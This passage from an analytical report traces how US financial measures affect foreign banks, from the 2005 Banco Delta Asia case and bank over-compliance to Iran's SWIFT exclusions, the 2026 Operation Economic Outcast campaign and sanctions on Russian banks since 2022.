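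The fifth measure was only a proposal when it was announced on 15 September 2005, and no American bank was under any order to close an account for the next nineteen months.

Customers quickly began withdrawing their money, but reports differ on how much. Radio Free Asia's *Macau Calls For Calm in Wake of U.S. Money-Laundering Charge* (2005) reported withdrawals of about $5 million on the Friday after the announcement, while South China Morning Post's *The man who forced Pyongyang back to the table* puts the run at more than $130 million in a single trading day. The bank reported deposits of about $390 million just before the announcement, so the first figure would be about 1 percent of deposits and the second a third. The larger figure fits better with the authorities' response. Macau's government appointed two delegates to help run the bank, and its notice, *CE appoints two delegates to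 participate in the administration of Banco Delta Asia*, described withdrawals over two days as abnormal. A three-person committee soon replaced the bank's senior management.

On 16 September, Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, wrote to every bank it supervised, telling them to consider what to do about any relationship with Banco Delta Asia (*Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act*, 2005). The same day, it put a KPMG accountant in charge of Banco Delta Asia's Hong Kong subsidiary.

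Correspondent banks also left, and they did so before the American ban took effect. In 2005 the bank had accounts in Europe, Asia, Australia, Canada and the United States. By the time FinCEN issued *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (2007), the final rule that imposed the fifth measure from 18 April 2007, the bank said that many of its correspondents had dropped it and that it had no American account left. FinCEN knew of no American bank that still held one, and argued from this that the ban would cost American banks very little. It also noted that no other country had taken similar action.

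### Returning $25 million

After the run, Macau's monetary authority froze about $25 million in 52 accounts linked to North Korea. North Korea responded by refusing to take part in the Six Party Talks, the negotiations over its nuclear weapons programme, until the United States lifted what Pyongyang called sanctions. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. In February 2007 the two sides agreed on first steps toward disarmament, and the United States promised to resolve the issue of the frozen money.

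U.S. officials assumed the funds would be easy to return, because the United States had never frozen them and Macau was free to release them once the investigation ended. In March the Treasury announced that the money could go back, after North Korea promised to use it for humanitarian and educational purposes.

Returning the money took until June, partly because of ordinary banking problems. North Korea needed the permission of 52 account holders, some of whom were reportedly dead. It could have collected the money in cash, but according to the National Committee on North Korea's *North Korea and Banco Delta Asia*, most analysts thought it insisted on a bank transfer as a way back into the international financial system. That required another bank to accept money from Banco Delta Asia, and none would. Mainland Chinese banks refused, and Beijing said it could no longer force them, according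 to the South China Morning Post's *Russia adds intrigue to Banco Delta quagmire*. The American bank Wachovia considered accepting the transfer and then dropped out.

The press report *Macao Bank Allowed to Transfer $25 Million to North Korea* (2007) recounts that the Treasury signalled it would not punish a bank that helped. Still, no commercial bank volunteered. Treasury officials thought it improper for a regulator to ask banks for such a favour, so a diplomat, Christopher Hill, had to find one.

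Central banks finally moved the money. Banco Delta Asia paid it to Macau's monetary authority, which sent it to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Fed sent it to Russia's central bank, which forwarded it to a private bank in Vladivostok where North Korea had an account. Even Russia wanted a promise that its institutions would not face American penalties, and the American ambassador in Moscow had to give one.

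Observers at the time disagreed about whether the banks were protecting their reputations or were afraid of Washington. An official said that Wachovia had worried about handling "hot money," which suggests concern for its reputation. *Banco Delta Asia, North Korea's Frozen Funds & US Undermining* argued that banks were willing to deal with North Korea but too afraid to, and Russia's request for guarantees supports this view. The banks had reason to be afraid, because the Treasury's final rule stayed in force throughout and an informal assurance from one part of the government might not have bound a prosecutor or a later administration. Six Republican members of Congress asked for an inquiry into whether the transfer to the Federal Reserve had itself broken American money-laundering laws. If even a transfer to the central bank could prompt such a request, a private bank had little reason to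 rely on an informal assurance.

So private institutions, out of caution, had extended the exclusion further than the law required, and the government that prompted it could not easily reverse it. One senior American official seemed pleased about this and thought Iran would learn from the case that once a bank is in this position, "it's almost impossible to extract yourself."

Banco Delta Asia took fifteen years to extract itself. Its owners argued in *Petition of Mr. Stanley Au and Delta Asia Group (Holdings) Ltd* (Au, 2007) that FinCEN did not tell them its main worry, that they might regain control of the bank, until it issued the final rule. They also said that North Korean business brought in only about 7 percent of revenue, that the accountants Ernst & Young had found no actual money laundering, and that in 1994 American agents had asked Stanley Au, the chairman, to keep his North Korean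 customers because he was willing to share information about them.

FinCEN's defense of its evidence was fairly strong. The accountants had warned that their findings were not a reliable audit, partly because the bank's records might be incomplete, and FinCEN knew of North Korean accounts that the bank had not shown the accountants. One North Korean customer had deposited more than $50 million in cash in 2002 alone, without a credible explanation. *Banco Delta Asia comes clean over purchase of gold from North Korea* reports that the bank had also admitted to serving a North Korean bank that Washington had blacklisted. Banco Delta Asia was careless at best, but it lost its correspondent banks before it could respond, and the law did not require FinCEN to prove its claims in court first.

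FinCEN rejected the bank's last petition in September 2019 because it judged that the bank's controls were still inadequate. Eleven months later, FinCEN withdrew the finding to settle a lawsuit the bank had filed in 2013 (*Withdrawal of the Notice of Finding Involving Banco Delta Asia SARL*, 2020). The settlement meant that no court ruled on whether the finding was justified. FinCEN still uses this power regularly. In 2025 it cut off Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company, from the US financial system (*Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution*, 2025), and in August 2026 it proposed the same for the Emirati branches of Egypt's Banque Misr.

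### Why banks go further than the law

Bankers and regulators call this over-compliance, meaning that a bank refuses business the law allows because it fears the business might turn out to be forbidden or might look bad. Banks have a strong financial incentive to do this. Suppose a bank earns $30 for handling a $1 million payment and could face a $2 million penalty if the payment turns out to be illegal. One maximum penalty in about 67,000 payments would wipe out its income from all the others. Checking customers also costs money, so refusing everyone in a risky group is often the cheapest option.

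The same reasoning applies to whole banks. An American bank sees only the names in a small foreign bank's payment messages and has to rely on that bank to have checked its customers. If the account brings in little money, the American bank may close it, which is known as the withdrawal of correspondent banking. The foreign bank and its honest customers then lose their route to the dollar, and other banks in their country may be under the same suspicion.

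Enforcement is less severe than the arithmetic suggests. American officials typically penalize a bank only when they find a serious failure in its compliance programme, according to the Wall Street Journal's report in Mint. But a bank deciding whether to accept a customer cannot know how a prosecutor will judge that decision eight years later, and after 2014 it could look at BNP Paribas to see how bad the outcome could be.

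The extent of over-compliance is hard to measure, since a bank that turns a customer away rarely announces it or explains why. In their 2007 testimony to Congress, *Isolating Proliferators and Sponsors of Terror*, Treasury officials Daniel Glaser and Adam Szubin conceded that metrics for the impact of financial measures were difficult to come by. The best-known count comes from their colleague Stuart Levey, who told senators that by April 2006 at least two dozen financial institutions had restricted or ended their business with North Korea. FinCEN had encouraged this in December 2005, when it warned American banks to guard against North Koreans looking for new accounts and urged banks worldwide to take similar steps.

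Levey was open about how useful this was. The Washington Times (2007) quoted him as saying that banks "go way beyond what they're required to do," and that the private sector had greatly amplified the formal legal effect of naming one bank in Macau. He had an interest in making his department's work sound powerful, but Banco Delta Asia did lose its correspondents before the ban, which supports his account. So does the trouble over the $25 million, an embarrassment that Washington had no reason to exaggerate. In the same article, however, an unnamed executive at a large European bank said that banks were responding to the United Nations and the European Union as well as the United States, and to their own reluctance to do business with terrorists.

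Some of the people harmed had not been accused of anything. Au said his bank had more than 40,000 retail accounts, in a territory of about half a million people. About half of the frozen $25 million belonged to account holders whom American officials considered relatively legitimate, and about $7 million was associated with foreign customers of one North Korean bank, Daedong Credit Bank. Investors who were buying into Daedong threatened to sue if its customers' money went to the North Korean government.

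Such caution also falls on the wrong customers, those who are openly North Korean or Iranian or who simply come from a small country with a poor reputation, and it does much less against people who disguise themselves. The Treasury identified about $9 billion in Iranian funds that moved through American banks in 2024, mostly through front companies with accounts at foreign banks. Closing more correspondent accounts would stop some of that money, but the sanctions experts quoted in Mint warn that it would also leave the United States with less information about Iran's finances. Here the chokepoint effect weakens the panopticon effect, because a government can't use its banks to monitor payments that no longer pass through them.

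### Whether a dollar payment justifies American law

Defenders of this jurisdiction argue that a state may decide who uses its own banks, a principle few governments would dispute. Section 311 regulates whom American banks may serve. A foreign bank chooses to seek an account in New York, profits from it, and accepts the rules, and it can trade in euros if it dislikes them. BNP Paribas had also opened an office in New York, and its false records suggest that it understood the rules.

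The suspicions of crime were also well founded, and pressure got results that persuasion had not. Macau had drafted an anti-money-laundering law in 2003 but still had not adopted it when FinCEN made its finding. It passed one within seven months, and by November 2006 it had its first financial intelligence unit to collect reports of suspicious payments. Glaser and Szubin added that the Treasury had lifted some Section 311 findings after the targets reformed, though Banco Delta Asia's experience suggests that it could be slow to do so.

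The best legal objection is that clearing a payment in New York does not give the United States enough of a connection to regulate the trade behind it. International law lets a state regulate conduct mainly on its own territory and by its own nationals. In the yarn payment, two balances change in New York within moments, a step neither company chose for its own sake, yet American law then controls a sale between a Turkish and an Indian company. The United States used the same claim of jurisdiction to convict a French bank for serving Cuban clients, although European law did not forbid trade with Cuba. If every country whose currency is used abroad claimed the same power, companies would have to obey the foreign policy of several governments at once. Washington would be unlikely to accept such treatment of American companies that pay in euros or yuan.

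Consent is a weaker justification for US jurisdiction over foreign banks than it looks, because a bank that refuses a New York account gives up international banking. The customers and correspondent banks it needs already use dollars.

The objection seems stronger against some American measures than others. It is weak against the power to refuse a payment, since an American bank need not settle a transaction that American law forbids, and it is a weak defense for a bank that lied to get a payment through. It is much stronger against holding a foreign bank strictly liable for a payment it believed to be lawful. It is strongest against secondary sanctions, which can apply even when no payment passes through New York.

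Foreign governments have made the objection but have not been able to protect their banks from the consequences. Hong Kong's government says that it enforces United Nations sanctions but not those that individual countries impose on their own, which it considers a violation of international law. That position does little to help a bank in Hong Kong, which will lose its New York account if the Treasury disagrees. In 2005, Hong Kong's bank regulator passed on an American warning about a bank in Macau within a day.

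## Iran's exclusion from SWIFT and the 2026 sanctions campaign

In 2010 Congress threatened any bank in the world that served certain Iranian banks with the loss of its accounts in New York, a penalty that one bank in Macau had already suffered. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, when a European regulation required it, and again in 2018, even though European governments wanted trade with Iran to continue. In August 2026, nearly six months after the United States began bombing Iran, the Treasury opened a new campaign against the foreign banks that still handled Iranian money.

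### Lose Iran or lose New York

The US law behind secondary sanctions on banks is the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act, which President Barack Obama signed on 1 July 2010. Under section 104, the Treasury can forbid American banks to hold a correspondent account for a foreign bank, or set strict conditions on the account, if the foreign bank "knowingly" handled a "significant" transaction for certain Iranian clients. These are Iranian banks that Washington has sanctioned over weapons or terrorism, and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an armed force that also runs a large part of Iran's economy. A bank that should have known counts as knowing, and the Treasury decides what is significant. A Turkish bank could lose its New York account over such a transaction even if the transfer was in lira.

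In a defence act that Obama signed on 31 December 2011, Congress extended the threat of losing accounts at American banks to foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, which collected the country's oil revenue. A country could win an exemption for its banks by significantly reducing its purchases of Iranian oil, and American officials reviewed each exemption every 180 days. In effect, Washington was using banks' access to these accounts to negotiate how much Iranian oil Japan, India and South Korea bought.

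The Treasury carried out the threat against very few banks. In July 2012 it cut the Bank of Kunlun off from the U.S. financial system. Kunlun, a small Chinese bank, had moved hundreds of millions of dollars for Iranian banks. It had little business in the United States and went on serving Iran for years. The law works by deterring banks that need access to the U.S. financial system, so it has little effect on banks that don't.

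### SWIFT's first disconnection

Washington could not order SWIFT to drop its Iranian users, because carrying their messages broke no Belgian or EU law. In early 2012 American pressure came instead from an advocacy group, United Against Nuclear Iran, which campaigned publicly against SWIFT, and from a Senate committee, which approved a bill that would have let the president sanction SWIFT and its directors. European governments were also tightening their own sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. On 15 March 2012 they prohibited financial messaging services for the Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected those banks two days later. The EU wrote the ban into Regulation 267/2012 the following week.

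Iran's exclusion from SWIFT followed the pattern Farrell and Newman expected for a financial hub. The United States pressed for it, Europe agreed, and European law required it. SWIFT's chief executive, Lázaro Campos, called the step unprecedented and attributed it to multilateral action.

Losing SWIFT made payments slow and expensive but not impossible. A disconnected bank could still use telephone, fax or telex if its partners had staff willing to read and check messages by hand. Iranian banks that the EU had not listed kept their connections.

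Iran's crude oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013. Its exclusion from SWIFT and several other measures took effect within about a year of each other, so the drop is hard to attribute to SWIFT alone.

| Date | Measure | Effect on oil income |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2011 | The United States threatens banks that deal with Iran's central bank | Importing countries buy less to win exemptions |
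| 23 January 2012 | The EU agrees an oil embargo, in full force from 1 July | European refiners stop buying, and European insurers stop covering the cargoes |
| 17 March 2012 | SWIFT disconnects the listed Iranian banks | Payments become slower and costlier |
| 6 February 2013 | The United States confines oil revenue to accounts in the buying country | Iran can spend most of the money only on that country's goods |

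A comparison of exports before and after March 2012 therefore captures the combined effect of everything in the table. European refiners had bought about a fifth of Iran's oil, and the embargo would have stopped them even if every Iranian bank had stayed on SWIFT. Asian refiners cut their purchases because their governments wanted exemptions from American sanctions. The embargo and the Asian cuts explain much of the fall in exports, even without the SWIFT cutoff.

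Comparing the Iranian banks that lost SWIFT with those that kept it would not isolate the effect of disconnection well. The EU had also frozen the assets of the banks it listed, so European banks already could not deal with them. Losing SWIFT mainly affected the listed banks' dealings with banks outside Europe, and their customers could move to Iranian banks that were still connected. Disconnection probably did more damage to ordinary trade, such as an importer paying for machine parts, than to oil sales negotiated by governments.

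Iran's negotiators valued access to SWIFT. The nuclear agreement of July 2015, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, names SWIFT among the services that Iran would regain.

### Relief that the banks did not trust

Iranian banks began to reconnect to SWIFT in early 2016, but the large European banks still avoided business with Iran. The United States had lifted its secondary sanctions on most Iranian business but kept its primary sanctions, so no payment for Iran could pass through New York. BNP Paribas had pleaded guilty to violating US sanctions less than two years earlier.

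In May 2016 the US secretary of state, John Kerry, met European bankers in London and assured them that they could do legitimate business with Iran. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer, replied in the Wall Street Journal that his bank had no intention of doing so. As a Treasury official, Levey had described with satisfaction how banks went beyond what the law required. He now argued that the State Department was encouraging business that other American agencies might later punish. Iran wanted European banks to return, but, as in Macau, Washington could lift its own threat without being able to make private banks come back.

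### SWIFT acts without a European order

After President Trump left the agreement, the United States restored the last of its sanctions on Monday, 5 November 2018. The Friday before, SWIFT said it would disconnect some Iranian banks over the weekend. Gulf News' *SWIFT says decision ‘in the interest of stability’* reports that SWIFT cited the "stability and integrity of the global financial system" and did not mention the American sanctions.

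SWIFT's silence about Washington's role is understandable. In 2012 it could point to a European regulation, but by 2018 the EU had lifted its ban, was trying to save the nuclear agreement, and had just made it illegal for European companies to comply with the American sanctions. If SWIFT had said it was following Washington, it would have admitted to breaking European law.

In 2018, SWIFT suspended the Iranian banks without Europe's agreement, which Farrell and Newman's account implies Washington needed. US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had warned that SWIFT could face sanctions if it kept serving the banks on his list. SWIFT's directors were executives of large international banks, all of which needed New York to clear dollars. SWIFT's location in Belgium mattered less than its owners' dependence on this second hub, which Washington controlled alone.

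European opposition in 2018 was weak, so its failure does not prove that such opposition would always fail. No European government ordered SWIFT to keep the Iranian banks connected, and none announced a penalty when SWIFT disconnected them.

### Why European governments could not protect their own companies

The EU's main legal defence was its blocking statute, a regulation from 1996 that it had adopted in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. In August 2018 it added the revived Iran sanctions to the list of foreign laws that the statute covers. The statute does three main things:

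- It forbids European companies to comply with the listed laws, unless the European Commission allows an exception to avoid serious damage.
- It stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws.
- It lets a company that suffers losses because of the listed laws sue for damages in Europe.

A European company trading with Iran now faced conflicting American and European orders. Disobeying the American order could exclude it from the dollar, while disobeying the European one could bring a fine set by its member state. A court could impose that fine only if it could tell why the company had left Iran, and companies can always find commercial reasons to leave a country under sanctions.

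The European Court of Justice addressed this in a case that Iran's Bank Melli brought against Telekom Deutschland, which had cancelled the telephone contracts of the bank's German branch. The court held in December 2021 that the statute applied even though no American official had ordered Telekom to do anything. If the evidence suggested that a company had cancelled a contract to comply with the sanctions, the company had to prove another motive. But the court also told German judges to weigh the economic losses that Telekom risked, and Telekom's parent group earned about half of its revenue in the United States. This greatly weakened the ruling, because the companies with the most reason to comply with American sanctions also had the strongest defence for doing so.

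The French oil company Total had a contract to develop part of Iran's South Pars gas field. In May 2018 it said that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing and that Americans held more than 30 percent of its shares. It left the project that summer. The French government supported the nuclear agreement and wanted Total in Iran, but the government could not replace those banks. Even the European Investment Bank, which the EU's member states own, resisted a request from Brussels to finance business in Iran, because it raised money from investors who would avoid a bank under American sanctions.

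France, Germany and Britain also tried to build a channel that needed no transfer of money between Europe and Iran. In January 2019 they set up a company in Paris called INSTEX (Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges), which worked by matching European exports to Iran with imports from Iran. For example, if a German firm sells medicine to a hospital in Tehran while a French firm buys pistachios from an Iranian exporter, the French buyer pays the German seller in euros and the hospital pays the pistachio exporter in rials. INSTEX and a partner company in Tehran keep the accounts.

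INSTEX's design had two weaknesses. Trade had to balance, or one side's accounts would run out of money, and Europe had stopped buying Iran's main export, oil. INSTEX also began with food, medicine and medical devices, which American sanctions already exempted, so it offered least to the companies that most needed protection. Germany announced its first completed transaction, a shipment of medical goods, in March 2020, more than a year after the launch. The shareholders decided to close the company in March 2023 and blamed Iran for obstructing it, while Iran thought the Europeans had never been willing to take any risk.

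European governments were partly unable and partly unwilling to protect their companies from American sanctions. They could not give a company access to the American financial system, and their fines for complying with the sanctions were a weaker threat than losing that access. They could have threatened American banks in Europe with equivalent penalties, or paid Iran through their central banks and left Washington to decide whether to sanction those banks. They did neither because trade with Iran was worth far less to them than their relations with the United States. By 2025 their policy had changed, and France, Germany and Britain triggered the return of United Nations sanctions on Iran, while the EU restored its own.

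### Operation Economic Outcast

American policy reversed twice in the summer of 2026. The United States had begun bombing Iran on 28 February and stopped after 40 days. On 17 June the two countries signed a memorandum that opened 60 days for talks, and on 22 June OFAC issued a licence that temporarily eased restrictions on Iranian oil. OFAC had revoked the licence by early July, according to National Law Review's *United States Reverses Course on Iran* (2026). A bank that resumed Iranian business because of the licence could rely on it for perhaps two weeks.

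JNS's *Trump declares ‘economic D-Day’ for Iran* (2026) reported that on 19 August Trump promised an "economic D-Day" and threatened any country whose banks, businesses or airports gave Iran a lifeline. Five days later the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, launched Operation Economic Outcast. He said it would continue until "Tehran stands alone," according to the White House's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026).

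The legal measures of 24 August were narrower than that. Mondaq's *OFAC Launches “Operation Economic Outcast,” Significantly Expands Iran-Related Sanctions Risk* describes the main ones. OFAC can now sanction anyone, anywhere, who operates in the aviation, digital asset, gold, shipping or technology sectors of Iran's economy. It added these sectors under an executive order from 2020. It also sanctioned nearly 60 companies, people and ships, and suspended five licences that had allowed some family remittances, academic exchanges and sports events. Del Valle and Roy's *US unveils 'economic D-Day' against Iran, warns trade partners of sanctions* reports that Claire O'Neill McCleskey, a former Treasury official, told Bloomberg the launch appeared to be "just the threat" of more secondary sanctions under powers the Treasury already had.

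Bessent did not name any countries. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) identified China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as Iran's largest trading partners. Each government would have a deadline to end its dealings with Iran. When reporters asked why he was not punishing them immediately, he replied, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" Axios' *Trump's Iran "D-Day" leaves sanctions hammer hanging* (2026) called the launch an extended ultimatum, and the law firm Debevoise's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) described an attempt to use the threat of sanctions as diplomatic pressure.

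*US Treasury Secretary launches 'Operation Economic Outcast' aimed at isolating Iran* (Rennolds, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying at the launch that anyone who laundered money for Iran would "be removed from the US dollar system." This is a heavier penalty than removal from SWIFT, because a bank can send payment instructions without SWIFT but can't settle them in dollars without a correspondent bank. Bessent could also carry out the threat on his own authority, whereas removing a Turkish or Emirati bank from SWIFT would take a European order or the kind of pressure that Mnuchin applied in 2018.

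### Banque Misr and the banks on the list

The first bank targeted was the state-owned Banque Misr, Egypt's second-largest bank. On 28 August FinCEN proposed using Section 311 to close the US correspondent accounts of its five branches in the United Arab Emirates, and gave the public until 1 October to comment.

The Treasury estimated that the branches had processed about $1.8 billion between January 2024 and June 2026 for 103 companies that were "potentially part of" Iranian shadow banking networks, according to a release quoted in The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 183* (2026). These networks are made up of exchange houses and front companies that make payments for Iranians whose own banks can't. A few days later Bessent told Fox News that the bank had provided more than $1.8 billion to the Iranian regime since 2025, according to Mint's *Bessent warns Iran's global supporters*. He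 had shortened the period, dropped the word "potentially" and treated the companies' payments as the regime's money. The release is the more reliable source, and it describes the companies' links to shadow banking only as suspected.

The Treasury may have chosen Section 311 over OFAC's sanctions list to limit the damage. A listing would have required American banks to freeze the bank's money, which Mondaq explains can cut depositors off, disrupt innocent businesses and force the government of the country concerned to step in. A Section 311 measure takes away the bank's dollar accounts without freezing its money. FinCEN also limited its proposal to the Emirati branches, leaving out the parent bank in Cairo. *Bessent says US planning to sanction another bank this week*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, suggests that Washington was reluctant to penalize major trading partners.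 Bessent called that "a completely false narrative."

Banco Delta Asia had suffered a run within days of a similar proposal. About a week after the proposal against Banque Misr, the bank said its Emirati branches were operating normally. Its depositors had less reason to panic because it is a far bigger, state-backed bank and the proposal covered only part of it. Its correspondent banks in New York could still cut ties before any final rule, as Banco Delta Asia's had.

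OFAC sanctioned nine financial firms between 4 and 17 September, according to the law firm Bracewell's count in the National Law Review. Only two were banks. Golden Global, an investment bank in Turkey, was the kind of target the campaign seemed to promise, and OFAC listed two of its subsidiaries with it. The second bank, VTB, is one of the largest in Russia, but OFAC had already blocked it in February 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, so the new sanctions were a signal to Moscow and did VTB little further harm. The other five firms were exchange houses, digital-asset companies and similar businesses in the Emirates, Lebanon and Iran. On 1 October the Treasury also acted against A7, a Russian-linked payment network.

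Bracewell concluded that the threat to foreign banks "was not an empty one," which is fair for small and medium-sized banks. But the threat should most worry large banks with a great deal to lose in New York, and OFAC had not listed any of them except VTB, which had already lost what it had there.

The warnings grew sharper after August, when Bessent had spoken of deadlines and private diplomacy. On 5 October, OFAC told foreign banks still dealing with sanctioned Iranian banks to end those relationships immediately and warned that it could act against them without notice, as Israel National News' *US Treasury warns foreign banks* (2026) reported. An alert creates no new legal duty, but a bank that has read it will struggle to argue later that it did not know.

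OFAC targeted Iran's intermediaries in its sanctions rounds of 20 and 23 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Operation Economic Outcast Expands Focus On Iran’s Oil And Shadow Banking Networks* (2026) lists four men in the first round, whom OFAC linked to oil sales, and eight people and 22 firms in the second. None of the firms was a foreign bank, but they included ten companies in Dubai, Turkey and Hong Kong and an Iranian currency exchange that, according to the Treasury, handles tens of billions of dollars of trade a year.

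### The Chinese banks

China buys most of Iran's oil. Its largest banks clear enormous sums in dollars and are legally as exposed as Golden Global. Del Valle and Roy quote Jennifer Welch and Adam Farrar of Bloomberg Economics, who saw the "key test" as whether Washington would target large Chinese banks and energy companies and risk its trade truce with Beijing. Their colleague Chris Kennedy told Fortune (2026) that nothing was likely to change Iran's calculations unless Trump put Iran ahead of every other issue, "namely China." Bessent said that no one was beyond the reach of American sanctions, and that quiet diplomacy was the best way to deal with other countries.

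The United States and China are vulnerable to each other, as Keohane and Nye expected. Cutting off a major Chinese bank would disrupt American importers, American lenders and the markets in which both countries trade, and Beijing could retaliate. If Washington cut off a Turkish or Lebanese bank, almost all the damage would fall on Turkey or Lebanon. Washington controls the hub in every case, but it can use that control without serious harm to itself only against some of the countries that depend on it. Its choice of the Bank of Kunlun as a target in 2012 fits this pattern.

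### Money that still gets through

The Treasury estimated that about $9 billion in Iranian money moved through American banks in 2024. On 23 November 2026, FinCEN released a newer analysis of activity from January 2025 to August 2026 that it considered potentially linked to Iranian shadow banking. *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks* (Shalal, 2026) puts the total at nearly $15 billion, and *'Buried the head of the snake'* (Gulf News, 2026) puts it at $14.7 billion.

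The later figure is much larger, but it covers twenty months and works out to about $8.8 billion a year, almost the same as in 2024. If the two estimates are comparable, suspicious flows held steady through several months of war and the renewed "maximum pressure" campaign that Trump began in 2025.

The totals may not be comparable. Analysts can count only the flows that banks report and that they themselves recognize, so better detection would raise the total even if the flows were shrinking. Some of the companies may have no connection to Iran. Gulf News also reports that nobody has independently verified the Treasury's figures. The $14.7 billion covers a period ending in August 2026, so it is evidence about the sanctions that preceded Operation Economic Outcast and almost none about the campaign itself.

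Some leakage results from the dollar's popularity. Iran prefers to trade in yuan or cryptocurrency, according to Mint, but its suppliers often want dollars. Wall Street Journal reporters saw a $650,000 invoice from a Chinese supplier to an Iranian engineering firm for 150,000 circuit boards and sensors. The supplier wanted the money to clear through New York. It is unclear whether the firm paid. If it did, enforcement failed, but the payment left a record in the United States that investigators could find. Avoiding American banks altogether gets easier as the sanctions list grows, according to Mondaq, because sanctioned banks have more sanctioned partners to trade with.

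### Sanctions and the blockade

Iran's economy was in deep trouble in the autumn of 2026, and Bessent credited the pressure campaign. On 2 September, nine days into the campaign, he pointed to petrol queues, a falling currency and inflation above 100 percent. In the same interview he said that six weeks of strikes had come first, then the blockade, and "now" the sanctions. Problems that severe must mostly have come from the bombing, the blockade and years of earlier sanctions. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, conceded in late August that sanctions were hurting, but he can only have meant the older ones. The statistics are also shaky. Trump had recently put inflation at 350 percent, according to Güngör (2026), in *AS luncurkan Operasi Economic Outcast untuk putus jalur keuangan Iran*.

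The blockade and the financial measures affect different stages of an oil sale. A blockade stops the tanker, so there is no new oil to sell abroad. Financial sanctions make it harder to collect the money for oil already delivered and to spend it on imports. The Treasury itself credits the navy with stopping new shipments. Its release of 20 November, in Eurasia Review's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran’s Oil Sector* (2026), states that Iran had no oil at sea outside the blockade and had loaded none since the operation began. If that is true, a bank that stopped handling payments for new cargoes in September lost no business by doing so.

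The campaign could still have kept Iran from collecting money it was owed. According to the same release, Iran was trying to recover billions of dollars from the agents who had sold its oil, as one would expect if banks were refusing to transfer the money. But the Treasury also accuses many of those agents of keeping the revenue. Theft would cause the same shortage even without sanctions, although agents may find it easier to steal from a client who can't use a bank.

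If the campaign had a real financial effect, it was most likely through the Emirates. Shortly before the launch they halted all trade and financial transactions with Iran, which Bessent presented as a result of American pressure. Dubai was one of the main centres for Iran's payments, so a lasting halt would have hurt Iran more than anything OFAC did in September. But the Emirates depend on the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran was trying to keep closed, and had their own reasons to break with Tehran. The halt may not have been complete, as OFAC was still naming companies in Dubai three months later.

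The United States applied this pressure to make Iran reopen the strait and end the war on American terms, but by late November Iran had not done so. Iran's conditions for reopening were an end to hostilities, the lifting of the blockade and a waiver of sanctions. It evidently wanted relief from both the blockade and the sanctions, but its conditions don't show how much of the damage each caused.

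## Sanctions on Russian banks and reserves since 2022

Russia lost much of its access to SWIFT and the dollar within about a month of invading Ukraine on 24 February 2022, whereas Iran lost its access over many years. The United States, the European Union and their allies removed selected Russian banks from SWIFT, shut the largest ones out of dollar clearing, and immobilised roughly $300 billion of the central bank's reserves. The SWIFT removals were probably the least damaging of these measures, although people often describe all of them as cutting Russia off from SWIFT.

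### Messages, dollars and reserves

Suppose an importer in Moscow owes a company in Istanbul $1 million for machine parts. If the importer's bank has lost access to SWIFT, it can send the payment instruction through another channel, and the dollars can still move in New York. If the bank has lost its correspondent accounts, American banks must refuse the payment, and the importer keeps the money. If OFAC has blocked the bank, an American bank that receives the $1 million must freeze it. Immobilising the reserves stops Russia's central bank from spending the foreign currency it has saved, which it would normally sell to support the ruble or lend to banks short of dollars. It does not affect the importer's payment.

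| Measure | Legal basis and start | Size | Exception for energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from SWIFT | EU Regulation 2022/345, from 12 March 2022 | Seven banks at first, more than 100 by July 2026 | Sberbank and Gazprombank stayed connected at first |
| Exclusion from dollar clearing | US Executive Order 14024, from 24 February 2022 | Sberbank and VTB, with more than half of Russia's bank assets, then others | A US licence allowed energy payments until 12 March 2025 |
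| Immobilised reserves | US Directive 4 and an amendment to EU Regulation 833/2014, both 28 February 2022 | About $300 billion worldwide, about €210 billion of it in the EU | A US licence allowed some energy transactions with the central bank |

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022) excluded seven Russian banks from SWIFT, without naming it, by prohibiting anyone from providing "specialised financial messaging services" to them or to the Russian companies they majority-own. The biggest was VTB, Russia's second-largest bank. Al Arabiya's *EU excludes seven Russian banks from SWIFT* (2022) reported that, according to an EU official, governments had picked banks with ties to the Russian state. But the list omitted Gazprombank and Sberbank, the country's largest bank, which is majority state-owned. investingLive's *EU reportedly excludes seven Russian banks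 from SWIFT* noted that both were main channels for the oil and gas payments EU countries were still making.

The list has grown ever since, and the EU removed Sberbank from SWIFT in June 2022. In July 2025 the EU turned the messaging ban into a full transaction ban, which forbids EU companies to do any business with a listed bank, and added 22 banks to the 23 already covered (TASS, *EU bans transactions with 22 Russian banks*). The EU's 20th package brought the total to 70 (EUbusiness, *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia*), and the 21st added 33 more in July 2026 (Arendt, *EU adopts 21st package of restrictive measures against Russia*). On 23 November 2026 the European Commission proposed removing about 60 more from SWIFT (Report, *EU proposes 22nd sanctions package targeting Russian banks and energy*, 2026).

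The list of sanctioned Russian banks needed extending for more than four years because it left gaps. A Russian company whose bank lost its international connections could open an account at another. Reuters counted 213 Russian lenders with such connections in a report carried by the Oman Observer.

Washington moved quickly to restrict Russian banks' access to dollar payments. Russian banks traded about $46 billion in foreign exchange a day, 80 percent of it in dollars, according to the US Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Announces Unprecedented & Expansive Sanctions Against Russia* (2022). On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the Treasury gave American banks 30 days to close Sberbank's correspondent accounts and told them to reject its payments after that. It blocked VTB outright, along with three smaller banks with combined assets of $80 billion, and in April it blocked Sberbank too.

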